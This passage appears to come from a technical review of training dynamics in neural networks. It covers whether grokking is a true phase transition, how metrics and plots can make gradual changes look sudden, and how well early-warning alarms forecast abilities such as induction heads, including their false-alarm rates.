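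*Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a preprint, uses interventions on saved checkpoints to study how models learn to prefer the correct name in a sentence over one that has appeared twice. In a mature model, it replaces each attention head's output with an average, finds the head that contributes most to this preference, and traces that head back through earlier checkpoints. This can show that the mature model uses the head and when the head developed, but not whether the ability would have developed without it, since the model might have learned to use another head.

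### What each kind of intervention can establish

Suppressing a structure is evidence that an ability requires it if the ability never appears, even in a long run, and side effects don't explain its absence. If the ability appears late, the evidence is that the structure affects timing. To show that a structure is sufficient, a researcher would ideally add it to a run that would otherwise fail and see the ability appear. None of these experiments did that, so the evidence for sufficiency is weaker.

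| Intervention | Necessity | Sufficiency | Control of timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the weight norm at several levels (Truong and colleagues) | No particular norm is necessary over the range tested | Not tested | Strong evidence on modular addition without layer normalisation |
| Brief changes in weight decay (Lin and Wang) | Not tested | Not tested | Good evidence for weight decay, but not for the norm |
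| Boosting the defect (Xu) | Not tested | No consistent evidence | Mixed results |
| Suppressing the defect (Xu) | Weak, because the intervention is so broad | Not tested | Some evidence of delay |
| Suppressing or promoting grammar attention (Chen and colleagues) | Necessary for part of the ability | Promotion didn't raise the final score | Depends on when suppression ends |
| Training with one second-layer head (Singh and colleagues) | The other seven heads aren't necessary | One head is enough on this task | Extra heads bring the ability sooner |
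| Changing heads in a finished model (*Copying Before Suppression*) | Only for the finished model's performance | Not tested | None |

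## Testing whether a sudden change is a phase transition

The scoring rule, the axes of the plot and the spacing of the checkpoints can each make a gradual change in a network look sudden. To claim a phase transition in the physicist's sense, researchers have to rule out these effects and then show that the change gets sharper as the system grows.

### How a gradual change can look sudden

Suppose that a benchmark asks for an answer of ten tokens and gives credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰:

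| Probability of getting each token right | Loss per token | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% |

Nearly three-quarters of the fall in the loss happens before the benchmark score reaches 11%. Someone who saw only the last column would think the model had learned almost nothing for most of that time.

Schaeffer and others (2023) used this kind of argument against reports of emergent abilities, which seem to appear suddenly once language models reach a certain size. According to Barez and colleagues, Schaeffer's group argued that the jumps come from all-or-nothing metrics, while the probability the model gives to the right answer improves smoothly. The same arithmetic applies when performance is measured over training time instead of model size.

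Barez and colleagues accept that the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps, but say it can't explain all of them, because researchers have also found sharp changes in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in internal representations during a single run. Grokking on modular addition is a clear case, since the test loss is continuous and still drops steeply once weight decay removes the memorised answers. Barez and colleagues leave open which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change of mechanism.

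Averaging over different kinds of question can also produce a jump. Zhao considers a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions. Suppose half are easy, and over three checkpoints the model's accuracy falls from 60 to 50 to 40% on the easy questions while rising from 10 to 20 to 30% on the hard ones. The overall score stays at 35%. If accuracy over the next two checkpoints rises to 60 and 80% on the easy questions and to 40 and 50% on the hard ones, the overall score rises to 50 and 65%. Accuracy on the hard questions improved at the same rate throughout, but the average stayed flat and then rose sharply.

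A logarithmic time axis can also make a gradual change look sudden. Take a score that follows 1 − e^(−t/10,000), where t is the number of training steps. It rises fastest at the start, so it has no initial plateau. On a logarithmic axis, however, steps 1 to 10 take up as much room as steps 10,000 to 100,000. The score is 1% at step 100, 10% at step 1,000, 63% at step 10,000 and almost 100% at step 100,000, so the plot shows a long flat stretch and then a steep climb. In Power and colleagues' division example, the late rise in test accuracy similarly looks steeper on a logarithmic axis, where it fills only a sixth of the axis if the plot starts at step 1, compared with about 90% of a linear axis.

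Smoothing a curve usually makes a jump look gradual. It can also make one quantity seem to change before another when both changed at once. For example, if a measure and the model's accuracy both jump at step 10,000, and the researcher plots the measure's average over the surrounding 1,000 steps but leaves accuracy unsmoothed, the measure seems to start rising 500 steps before accuracy does. Averaging over seeds also blurs jumps if they happen at different steps in different runs. Widely spaced checkpoints, by contrast, can make a gradual change look instantaneous.

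### What the strict test requires

Replacing accuracy with a continuous metric doesn't settle whether a change sharpens with size. Besides a size variable and an order parameter, the strict test needs a control parameter, which is the quantity that carries the system across the boundary, like temperature for boiling water. A simple example shows what researchers look for. Let s be the size and x the control parameter, and suppose that the order parameter is

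A = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(x − 0.4))).

At size 50, A rises from 10% to 90% as x goes from 0.356 to 0.444. At size 400, the same rise happens between 0.3945 and 0.4055. The curve is smooth at every finite size, but it approaches a vertical step at x = 0.4 as the size grows. In a smooth crossover, the width of the rise stays about the same as the system gets larger.

Sharpening alone doesn't establish a phase transition, because the exact-match score also sharpens as answers get longer. The score climbs from 10 to 90% as the per-token accuracy p goes from 0.79 to 0.99 for ten-token answers, and from 0.977 to 0.999 for 100-token answers. The scoring rule alone causes this sharpening. But the midpoint of the climb also moves, from 0.933 to 0.993, and approaches 1 as answers get longer still. A careful test therefore also requires checking whether the curves for different sizes share a common boundary,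 and measuring something inside the network instead of its score.

### Grokking at different sizes

*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* applies this test to modular addition. The researchers use the prime p as the system size, so the task grows while the network stays the same. They argue that a larger prime gives a larger version of the same task, whereas changing the network's width or depth would produce a different kind of system. The control parameter is f, the fraction of the p² possible input pairs that are in the training set.

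The first experiment used a two-layer transformer trained for up to 40,000 steps, with 13 primes from 53 to 251, ten fractions from 0.15 to 0.80, and 50 seeds for each combination. A follow-up covered six primes from 149 to 397 and 11 closely spaced fractions from 0.36 to 0.46.

Their order parameter, the spectral head-tail contrast, measures whether the network's activations vary mainly along a few directions. They ran the network on held-out pairs, recorded the activations just before the output layer and calculated how much of the variation lay along each of 128 perpendicular directions, ranked from largest to smallest. The contrast is

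m = log(share of the top five directions / share of all the others).

If the variation were spread evenly, the top five directions would hold about 4% of it and m would be −3.2. If they held half of it, m would be 0, and if they held 99%, m would be 4.6. A network that has learned to place numbers on a few circles should have a high m, but the formula doesn't depend on circles or any other algorithm.

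The most basic result is that the change in m from low to high takes place over a narrower range of fractions as the prime gets larger. To find out whether the different primes share a boundary, the researchers used a quantity that resembles the Binder cumulant, a standard tool in the physics of phase transitions:

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²)

where ⟨ ⟩ means the average over seeds. If all 50 seeds end with the same m, U is 0.67. If half end at 1 and half at 4, it is 0.41. If 45 end at 0.5 and five at 4, it is −1.57. U therefore depends on how the seeds differ from one another.

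The method relies on a result about behaviour near a continuous transition, where the order parameter should follow

m = p^(−a) × F((f − f_c) × p^b)

for some constants a and b, some function F and a boundary at f_c. The factor p^(−a) appears to the fourth power in both the top and the bottom of the fraction in U, so it cancels. At the boundary, f − f_c is zero whatever the prime. U should then have the same value for every prime, and curves of U against f should all cross at f_c. A smooth crossover has no such common point.

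In the first set of runs, the curves crossed near a fraction of 0.39, with a spread of 0.057 between pairs of primes and no significant drift as the primes grew. In the follow-up, they crossed near 0.418, with a spread of 0.019. The curves for subtraction and multiplication also crossed, at somewhat higher fractions than those for addition.

The exact position is less certain than the second spread suggests, because the two estimates differ by more than 0.019. The researchers also averaged only the crossings in the main cluster. An earlier analysis of addition, done before they chose this selection, put the boundary at 0.411. The result could also depend on how many directions count as the top group, because U was designed for quantities symmetric around zero, such as magnetisation, and adding a constant to every m changes U. Using three directions instead of five led to the same conclusion,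 but using ten weakened the contrast.

### Ruling out a smooth crossover

At a phase transition, the seeds should disagree most near the boundary, and the peak in their disagreement should keep growing with size. In a smooth crossover, the peak should level off. The researchers measured disagreement as the variance of m across seeds, multiplied by the number of seeds, and fitted two formulas to the height of the peak:

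transition: height ∝ p^c
crossover: height ∝ 1 − e^(−bp)

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) rewards a close fit and penalises each adjustable parameter. The transition and crossover formulas both have two parameters, so the difference in their AIC depends only on the fit. The AIC favoured the transition formula by 11.4 in the first set of runs and by 16.8 in the follow-up, and a difference above 10 usually counts as strong evidence. If each prime supplied one data point, the crossover formula's squared error was about 2.4 times the transition formula's in the first set and about 16 times in the follow-up.

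This is good evidence against that particular crossover formula, which describes a peak whose growth slows from the start. But a peak that grew faster and faster up to a prime of 400 and levelled off at 2,000 would also be a crossover, and neither formula would describe it. The preprint acknowledges that it tested only the simplest alternative. Its largest prime is only 7.5 times its smallest, a narrow range for judging what happens as the size goes to infinity.

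### A boundary in the data, not in time

The transition in these experiments occurs as the fraction of data used for training changes. For each run, the researchers averaged m over the last 40 measurements, which cover the final 1,000 steps. They found that networks trained on 35% of the pairs tend to end up in a different state from networks trained on 45%, and that the boundary between these states gets sharper as the prime increases. The results don't show that the rise in test accuracy within a single run is a phase transition in time.

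The boundary also doesn't hold for modular addition in general. Nanda and colleagues' networks generalised after training on 30% of the pairs modulo 113, well below 0.39. When the researchers varied weight decay at the same prime, the region where grokking occurred shifted.

The preprint also doesn't establish whether the transition is first-order or continuous. In a first-order transition, two distinct states can coexist at the boundary, as ice and water do at 0°C. In a continuous transition, the difference between the states shrinks to zero at the boundary. If grokking were first-order, some seeds near the boundary should end up clearly in one state and some in the other, and the lowest value of U should be negative for large primes. Extrapolated to infinite size, that lowest value was 0.001 ± 0.157 in the first set of runs, which tentatively suggests a continuous transition, and −0.67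 ± 0.11 in the follow-up, which suggests a first-order one. But at the two largest primes, the values of m across seeds formed a single cluster, when a first-order transition should produce two. A few extreme seeds can make U negative on their own, so the follow-up doesn't show which kind of transition it is.

### Lining up runs on the event

Wang (2026), in the single-author preprint *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, looks for a transition in training time. The measure comes from a model of earthquakes, in which a small slip can set off a cascade of others. Wang takes the gradient at some point in training and treats each weight as a node in a fixed random graph, which is unrelated to the network's own connections. Any weight whose gradient is in the top 10% by size passes 30% of its value to its neighbours. This may push them over the threshold too, so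 the process repeats for up to 20 rounds. The size of the resulting avalanche is the total number of times weights pass on value.

Wang then compares networks of different widths. If N is the number of weights, the largest avalanche should grow roughly as

largest avalanche ∝ N^D

where D is the effective dimension of the cascade. For transformers trained on addition modulo 59, D was 1.12 before grokking and 0.92 afterwards. Between the smallest and largest of the six networks, which had 6,635 and 115,003 weights, the largest avalanche would grow about 24-fold at the first value and about 14-fold at the second. Wang interprets the passage through D = 1 as a critical point.

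No such crossing is evident when Wang plots D against the number of epochs (passes through the training data). It appears only after each run's clock has been reset around its own moment of grokking:

t = (epoch − g) / g

where g is the epoch at which test accuracy first exceeds 99%. There is a good reason for doing this. Across all the widths in the study, g ranged from 29 to 3,000. At epoch 500, one network may have generalised long ago while another is still memorising, and a slope fitted through both would mix two stages of training.

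Aligning runs at the moment of grokking almost guarantees that a change will appear near t = 0, because any quantity that differs between memorising and generalising networks will change around then. The evidence is weaker for the distinctive claim that D passes through exactly 1 at t = 0. Close to that point, D was already 0.89 for modulus 59 and 0.91 for modulus 47, both with an uncertainty of 0.03. The window that Wang calls critical runs from t = −0.5 to 0.5, which is epochs 1,500 to 4,500 for a network that groks at epoch 3,000.

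Wang points out that purely random gradients also produce D = 1. The argument therefore rests on D crossing 1, and on a second task, XOR, in which D rises through 1 instead of falling. XOR has only four possible inputs and the network trains on all of them, so it has no unseen examples to generalise to, and its sudden improvement isn't grokking.

D stayed above 1 in runs that never grokked, which is a useful control. Wang suggests that D could give early warning, since it separated the two groups 100 to 200 epochs before grokking. However, D is a slope fitted across networks of several sizes, so it can't be monitored in a single training run. The study also doesn't test whether the change in D becomes sharper as networks grow, because calculating D uses all the variation in size.

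### Grokking as slow settling

*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* cites Zhang and others (2025) as arguing that grokking is a slow relaxation, like that of glass, and not a phase transition. Glass forms when a liquid cools too quickly for its molecules to arrange themselves into a crystal. They get stuck in a disordered arrangement and then settle extremely slowly, without any sharp change of state. On this view, memorisation would correspond to the disordered arrangement, which the network falls into quickly, and generalisation would result from the slow settling.

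The preprint replies that a shared boundary, a growing peak and a change that sharpens with size fit a phase transition better than a general slowdown. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because the networks trained for at most 40,000 steps. Suppose that removing each percentage point of data increases the number of steps needed to generalise by 45%, which is close to the rate that Power and colleagues found on another table. A network that needs 10,000 steps with 42% of the pairs would then need about 44,000 with 38%, and would not generalise within the limit. A smooth increase in training time would therefore produce an apparent boundary between networks that generalise and networks that don't.

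The limit also affects large primes more. With 40% of the pairs used for training and batches of 512, 40,000 steps are about 18,000 passes through the training data for a prime of 53, but only about 325 for a prime of 397. Repeating the experiment with much longer runs would help distinguish the two explanations. Slow settling would look more likely if the boundary moved steadily towards smaller fractions as the limit rose, while a boundary that stayed near 0.4 would strengthen the case for a phase transition.

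### Counting threshold crossings

Some researchers use the term "phase transition" much more loosely. In *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training-Time Predictor of Test Accuracy in ResNets*, Jithendrakumar (2026) fine-tuned image-recognition networks with 18, 50 or 101 layers and counted the "phase transitions" in each. The count depends on class separability, the share of the variation in a layer's activations that lies between image classes instead of within them. Jithendrakumar measured this in four parts of the network every five epochs, for 50 epochs, and counted a transition whenever it had changed in any part by more than 5% of its starting value.

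A steady drift can pass this test again and again. If separability started at 0.20 and rose by 0.012 between checks, it would follow a straight line and still register a transition every time. Something like this may have happened in the larger networks. There were at most ten comparisons per run, and on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the deepest network averaged 8.7 transitions:

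| Network | Average number of transitions | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 0.7 | 85.5% |
| 50 layers | 7.7 | 79.6% |
| 101 layers | 8.7 | 74.0% |

Networks with more transitions tended to have lower test accuracy, with a correlation of −0.84 over 30 runs. But the number of layers alone had a stronger correlation with accuracy, at −0.93. When Jithendrakumar compared only runs of the same network, the correlation between transitions and accuracy on CIFAR-10 was just +0.04. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the number of transitions correlated slightly more strongly with accuracy than depth did (−0.87 against −0.86). Within each kind of network, however, the correlation was −0.26, too weak to distinguish from chance with 15 runs.

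The study acknowledges most of these limits and distinguishes its transitions from grokking. Its count takes little compute and may be a useful record of how much a network reorganises during fine-tuning. The study provides no evidence of a phase transition in the strict sense, because it does not test whether the changes sharpen with size.

### Whether a smooth progress measure rules out a phase transition

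Restricted loss falls gradually while a network learns modular addition. This doesn't show that grokking is a gradual process rather than a phase transition, partly because every quantity changes smoothly in a finite system. Even a perfect order parameter would change smoothly in a network trained modulo 113. A transition could be detected only by comparing how the order parameter behaves in systems of different sizes.

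A progress measure may also track what drives the transition rather than the transition itself, in which case a smooth change in the measure isn't evidence against a phase transition. The temperature of water in a kettle, for example, rises smoothly to 100°C before the water boils. Zhao describes a similar picture for training, in which an effective cost with two low points, one for memorising and one for generalising, governs the network's state. Suppose that the memorising solution always has a cost of 5, while the cost of the generalising solution starts at 8 and falls steadily by 1 every 1,000 steps. A measure of which solution has the lower cost would jump at step 3,000, even though a measure of the generalising solution's cost would be smooth throughout.

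Hidden progress is therefore compatible with a phase transition. To test for a transition in training time, researchers could train networks of several sizes and measure how long an internal order parameter takes to go from 10 to 90% of its final value, as a share of the total wait for grokking. If the share stayed at, for example, 20% as the networks grew, grokking would be a smooth crossover in time. If it fell from 20 to 10 to 5%, that would be evidence of a transition, even if restricted loss declined just as gradually at every size.

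## Forecasting trials and false alarms

To forecast a sudden change, a researcher has to make a prediction while the scores are still flat, then check it on new runs, including some in which the change never happens. Researchers have tested very few progress measures this way. In most earlier attempts, they predicted something easier, such as whether a network would ever improve or how long networks with the same settings usually take to do so.

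### Oscillations in the early loss

In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tried to predict from the first 400 steps of training whether a network would grok. They trained two-layer transformers on half of the addition table modulo 97, using many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. For each combination, they removed the slow trend from the training loss and measured the variance of what was left, which is larger when the loss swings further from its trend.

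They compared this variance with the validation accuracy after 10,000 steps and found similar patterns across the settings. In the run they plot, the network memorised its training pairs within 300 steps and generalised around step 7,000, so a correct prediction at step 400 would have come about 6,600 steps before generalisation.

However, the comparison is between two coloured maps, and the main text gives no alarm threshold and no counts of false alarms or misses. False alarms seem likely, because high learning rates made the oscillations stronger without making the networks grok. The networks also generalised best at low learning rates and low weight decay, so someone might have predicted the outcome just as well from the settings as from the loss. A network that hadn't generalised by step 10,000 may only have needed more time.

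### Predicting induction heads from the training settings

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, forecast the timing of a change before training starts. They trained small language models on a billion tokens of web text each, varying the batch size B (the number of sequences in each update) and the context size C (the number of tokens in each sequence). Their results fit the formula

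updates until induction heads start to form ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62).

With batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch size reduces the wait to about 2,200 updates but raises the total to 71 million tokens. The number of weights made no significant difference.

The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986. But updates ranged in size from 500 tokens to 2 million, and over such a wide range the correlation can be almost perfect even when individual predictions are far off. The formula gives about 0.8 billion tokens for Pythia, a family of open language models trained on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens at a time. Howe found no sign of induction heads in these models at 1.07 billion tokens and strong ones at the next checkpoint, at 2.1 billion. The two studies date the change differently, which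 may explain part of the gap.

The formula can also predict a starting point for induction heads that never form. With batches of 16 sequences of 16 tokens each, it predicts that the heads will start to form after about 9 million tokens. Aoyama and colleagues trained a model with those settings for a billion tokens, and no induction heads appeared. Such short sequences rarely contain a repeated pair of tokens, so learning to copy would do little to improve the model's predictions. The researchers separately work out how often and how reliably pairs must repeat for the heads to form.

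A formula based on settings can't explain differences in speed between runs with the same settings. Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of their configurations with two more seeds and found little variation, but their checkpoints were 10 million tokens apart for much of the relevant period, so small differences would have been hard to see. In Howe's 30 runs with identical settings, the slowest took 31% longer than the fastest.

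### A forecast from spectral entropy

Hennick and Corlouer (2026), according to Howe, derived warning signals from spectral measures, such as spectral entropy, for four settings in which networks change abruptly, but reported no lead times, false-alarm rates or comparisons with simpler methods.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, went further and published a forecasting formula. (Some of them also worked on the preprint that held the weight norm fixed.) They recorded the activations just before a transformer's output layer and calculated

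H = −(sum of pₖ log pₖ) / log d

where pₖ is the share of the variation along direction k, and d is the number of directions, here 128. If the variation is spread evenly over all 128 directions, H is 1. An H of 0.78, about where their networks started, is what 44 equally strong directions would give. An H of 0.609 corresponds to about 19.

In ten runs of addition modulo 97, H fell during the plateau, and the networks generalised when it was about 0.609 on average. From these runs they fitted the formula

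steps remaining ≈ 245,000 × (H − 0.609)^1.65.

The formula predicts about 5,500 more steps before generalisation when H is 0.709, and about 1,750 when H is 0.659. It accounts for just over half of the variation in the remaining time (R² = 0.543). Truong and colleagues put the 95% margin for a single forecast at roughly 6,000 steps either way. A forecast of 5,500 steps is therefore compatible with generalisation at any time in the next 11,500 steps, in runs that take 14,360 steps on average.

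The forecasts are much less precise than the headline figures, an average error of 4.1% and an average warning of 12,370 steps, suggest. The error was measured just before each network generalised, when always guessing "now" would have given an error close to zero. The warning time runs from the first moment the forecast was within 20% of the truth, and nobody watching the run could have known that this moment had arrived. A constant guess of step 14,360 would meet the same condition from the first step in any run that generalised between about step 12,000 and step 18,000.

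They compared H with the weight norm, a stand-in for the training loss, and several other quantities, and H did best by a wide margin. They left out elapsed time, an obvious alternative because the time remaining falls by one with every step.

### Errors in the entropy statistics

The paper reports a correlation of −0.248 between the weight norm and H, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.049 to 0.050, which can't be right because the interval doesn't contain the estimate. If the true correlation were zero, a sample of 1,556 pooled measurements would usually give a value within 0.05 of zero, so the printed interval looks like the range expected by chance rather than the uncertainty in the estimate. The usual formula gives a confidence interval from about −0.29 to −0.20.

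Even that corrected interval is too narrow, because it treats the measurements as independent. They come from only ten runs, measured every 200 steps, and H barely changes between consecutive measurements. The paper's interval for R², 0.513 to 0.573, has the same problem.

The claim that H falls below 0.609 before generalisation in every run is also doubtful. The threshold is the average value of H at the moment of generalisation, and individual values ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. If H falls steadily, as Truong and colleagues report, the network that generalised at 0.654 had not yet fallen to 0.609. The average lead of 1,020 steps was measured for a different signal, a drop in H of more than 0.05 within five measurements. On rearrangements of five objects, that signal came before generalisation in only five of ten runs.

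They also tested whether the fall in H matters by mixing 10% of another example's activations into each example's during training. This kept H higher and delayed generalisation by about 5,000 steps. The reported p-value of 0.044 comes from a one-sided test, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. A larger experiment that also controlled the weight norm found a longer delay and much stronger statistical evidence. But mixing examples also makes the task harder to learn, which could itself delay generalisation.

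H also collapsed in simpler, attention-free networks that never grokked, which is the clearest problem with using it as an alarm. Truong and colleagues conclude that, in their experiments, the collapse is necessary but not sufficient for grokking. An alarm based on it would have gone off in those networks, and the forecasting formula, which they fitted only to runs that generalised, would have predicted a time for grokking.

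### A test on 30 small language models

Howe treats early warning as a forecasting problem, with rules fixed in advance, new runs to score them on and runs designed to fail. The main experiment used an artificial language in which each token strongly influences the next. Its texts also contained repeated passages, at varying distances so that a network couldn't succeed by always copying from the same number of tokens back. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on this language with different seeds. Ten more were trained on text with no repetition, and another five had only one layer, so none of these 15 could learn to copy with induction heads.

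Howe dated the ability from when repetition lowered the loss by at least 2 on two consecutive checks. A drop of 2 means the network gives the right token about 7.4 times as much probability. The alarm was a first-layer head scoring at least 0.10 for attention to the previous token, because induction heads rely on such a head.

The best training-loss threshold ranked the runs as well as the previous-token alarm did, but typically gave only 50 steps of warning, compared with 975. At worst, the loss alarm came 25 steps after the ability appeared, while the previous-token alarm still came 825 steps before it. Howe also found that the first faint signs of copying in the network's outputs did not predict when the ability would appear (correlation −0.03).

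To turn the alarm into a forecast, Howe measured how much the number of steps between the alarm and the ability varied in 15 of the runs, then tested the forecast on the other 15. With so few runs and a target success rate of 90%, the standard method sets the margin at the largest error among the first 15. The forecast that copying would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm was right in all 15 test runs. Even if the true success rate were only 82%, all 15 forecasts would be right about one time in 20.

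### Blind tests of the forecast

Howe then fixed the whole rule and applied it to new runs with different settings:

| Setting | Abilities that appeared inside the forecast window | Median lead |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 15 test seeds | 15 of 15 | 975 steps (all 30 runs) |
| Wider network and less repetition | 10 of 10 | 1,012 steps |
| New artificial language | 9 of 10 | 988 steps |

Each of the two new settings also included three runs that couldn't learn to copy, and the alarm stayed silent in all six.

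These results looked better than they were, because neither change had much effect on the speed of learning. When Howe halved the learning rate, the gap between the alarm and the appearance of the ability grew 2.27-fold, from about 975 to over 2,200 steps. Halving the batch size increased the gap 2.35-fold. A window that closed after 1,125 steps would have missed the ability in most of these runs.

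The gap did remain a fairly stable share of the total wait. Over 80 runs, the alarm came a median of 84% of the way to the ability, with a range of 74 to 90%. Howe therefore proposed a second rule, that the ability appears at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm. This rule was right in all five runs at a learning rate that earlier runs hadn't used.

This rule is more reliable when the settings change, but it is much less precise. After an alarm at step 5,500, it gives a window from about step 6,100 to step 7,500. That window is almost 1,400 steps wide, only somewhat narrower than the 1,750-step range in which all 30 original runs learned to copy. The rule therefore adds little for a developer who already knows how long such runs usually take. It is more useful after a change of settings, when the usual timing no longer applies. Howe has no explanation for why the alarm comes at this point.

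Howe published each rule and prediction in a public code repository before the runs they applied to, and reports the predictions that failed along with those that succeeded. This makes it harder to adjust a rule to fit the results. But the work is a single-author preprint, Howe owns the repository, and no outside organisation registered the plans or checked when the runs took place, so someone else needs to repeat the forecasts.

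### A precursor with another use

The alarm gave no false warnings in the first experiment partly because of how simple the language was. When each token depends only on the one before it, a network can predict well from the current token alone. A head that looks at the previous token is then useful only for copying, and networks that couldn't learn to copy never formed one. (This surprised Howe, who had predicted false alarms.)

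Howe designed a language in which the next token also depends on the token before the current one. Attending to the previous token therefore helped every network predict the next one, which explains why all ten runs that couldn't learn to copy produced false alarms, between steps 650 and 4,400.

Requiring a second signal eliminated false alarms in the ten blocked runs. The new alarm went off only if, at the same check, the previous-token head was present and the network's outputs showed early signs of copying. In ten runs that did learn to copy, it correctly predicted the order in which they did so, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. The behavioural signal would not have been enough alone either, since it went off prematurely in two runs.

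The combined alarm is less of a purely internal warning, because it goes off only after the behaviour has started to change. It is early only if the ability becomes important after that point, so it would come too late if a weak version of the skill were already dangerous.

Induction is also an unusually favourable case, because researchers know which other skill uses the same head. A structure in a large language model may serve dozens of purposes that nobody has listed.

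### False alarms in grokking

Howe developed these methods on 466 earlier grokking runs, which used modular arithmetic and handwritten digits. Interventions in some of the runs changed the time to generalise by up to a factor of 100.

For the digits, norm-based alarms failed once the interventions separated the norm from the outcome. Howe found a partial remedy by combining two signals, one for whether the network's activations contained the information it needed and one for whether the norm was in a range that earlier experiments had shown to permit generalisation. Together they gave a median warning of 12,400 steps under the interventions, with no missed runs. The range may have still worked because it came from those earlier experiments and was not fitted to ordinary runs.

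For modular arithmetic, no alarm could detect the successful runs while keeping false alarms below 5%. Some of the networks had formed the right internal structure but were prevented from generalising, and their progress signals were stronger than those of successful networks shortly before they generalised. This is a serious problem for any measure of how complete a circuit is, because a finished circuit may have no effect on behaviour while something else in the network overrides it.

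### Pythia and OLMo

Language models trained by other organisations provide a limited check. In the Pythia models, by 1.07 billion tokens, the previous-token score had reached 0.37, about ten times its starting level. The prefix-matching score for induction heads was still 0.019 at that point, but it was 0.93 by the next checkpoint. The previous-token alarm came before the best loss threshold in four of the five versions Howe examined.

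The same order appeared in two generations of OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The first had a previous-token head at 8 billion training tokens but could not copy well until 12 billion. The second had the head but could not copy at 1 billion tokens, and could copy by 21 billion. Howe had no measurements between those two points, so the head might have preceded copying by anywhere from a small fraction of a billion tokens to about 20 billion.

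The order of events is therefore not unique to artificial languages, but these models can't show whether anyone could have forecast the timing. All five Pythia versions used the same batch and context sizes and acquired the ability between the same two checkpoints, so there were no differences in timing to predict. There were also no runs in which the ability never appeared.

One Pythia model later lost part of the ability. Its prefix-matching score fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens, so a warning that a capability is about to appear doesn't guarantee that the finished model will have it.

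### What the false-alarm counts can establish

Across the experiments with artificial languages, Howe trained 33 networks that couldn't learn to copy. The alarm, used in its combined form where necessary, didn't go off for any of them. If the true false-alarm rate is f, the chance of no false alarms in 33 independent runs is (1 − f)³³. This falls to 5% when f is 8.7%, so the results are compatible with a false-alarm rate of almost 9%.

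That calculation also assumes that all 33 runs were equally likely to cause a false alarm. The one-layer networks and the networks without repeated text were easier cases than the ten runs in which the previous-token head had another use. The limit for those ten runs alone is 26%.

How much a false-alarm rate matters depends on how rare the capability is. Suppose that a dangerous capability appears in 2% of training runs, and that an alarm catches every case but also goes off in 5% of the other runs. In 1,000 runs:

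| | Runs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Capability appears | 20 | 20 |
| Capability doesn't appear | 980 | 49 |

Only 20 of the 69 alarms, or 29%, are right. With a false-alarm rate of 8.7%, the share falls to 19%.

An alarm that is right 29% of the time can still be useful, since the probability of the capability was only 2% before the alarm. Such an alarm would easily justify a day of extra testing, but perhaps not abandoning an expensive training run. For 90% of alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.2%. Showing that the rate is that low takes roughly 1,300 runs in which the capability does not appear and there are no false alarms.

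The false-alarm rate also has to apply to a whole run rather than a single check. If an alarm had a 0.1% chance of going off by mistake at each of 200 independent checks, it would go off by mistake at least once in about 18% of runs. Watching for many capabilities at once would increase false alarms in the same way.

### Measures that moved too late

A measure can also fail by giving no signal until the change is almost over. Lin and Wang tested several older measures on parity matching, the even-or-odd task from their weight-decay experiments. Four of their runs had plateaus lasting thousands of epochs, and they computed the measures from checkpoints saved during training.

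Restricted loss was adapted by arranging the network's outputs in a 48 by 48 grid, with one cell for each pair of numbers. The correct answers form a checkerboard on this grid. Restricted loss keeps only a constant and the part of the output that follows this pattern, and measures how well they predict the answers for the test pairs. It stayed near chance for almost the entire plateau and began to fall only about 50 epochs before the ordinary test loss. Excluded loss, the training loss after the checkerboard part is removed from the output, kept falling and rose only around the time the network generalised.

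Two measures based on the work of Barak and colleagues did no better. The overall distance of the weights from their starting values levelled off early in training. The strength of the checkerboard pattern in the fourth hidden layer stayed near zero and rose only when the test loss fell.

| Measure | During the plateau | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted loss | Near chance | About 50 epochs |
| Distance of weights from the start | Levelled off early | None |
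| Checkerboard pattern in the fourth layer | Near zero | None |

Lin and Wang's test of weight movement differs slightly from the original by Barak and colleagues, measuring the combined movement of all the weights instead of the largest movement of any single weight. If a few important weights kept growing while thousands of others stayed still, that growth could be hard to see in the combined distance.

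Restricted loss can also fail to show early growth, because a loss changes little while the logits are small. Suppose the checkerboard part of the output favours the right answer by a logit of 0.0001, and this grows a hundredfold to 0.01. The restricted loss falls only from 0.6931 to 0.6882, which would look flat on most plots. Plotting the size of the checkerboard part on a logarithmic scale might have given an earlier warning, if the growth was steady and large enough to stand out from chance patterns.

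The network may well have been making progress that these measures didn't detect. The effects of brief changes in weight decay became predictable about 4,000 epochs before the network generalised, which suggests that something important had already changed. Restricted loss had shown thousands of steps of progress on modular addition, but it gave almost no warning on parity matching, even though it was built around a rule known in advance to be correct.

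### Forecasting a large training run

Howe's method requires a group of runs to calibrate the forecast, another group in which the capability can't appear, and a known precursor. A company training its largest model usually has none of these.

A large model is trained only once, because each run costs too much to repeat. Smaller models can be trained repeatedly to find a timing rule, but the rule then has to hold for the large model. The fixed window stopped being reliable when only the learning rate changed, and a large model differs from a small one in many more ways. The random seed adds further uncertainty, because nobody can tell in advance whether the one large run will be typical. Barez and colleagues cite van der Wal and others (2025), who found that capabilities usually emerge at similar stages in runs with different seeds, but that some runs differ substantially.

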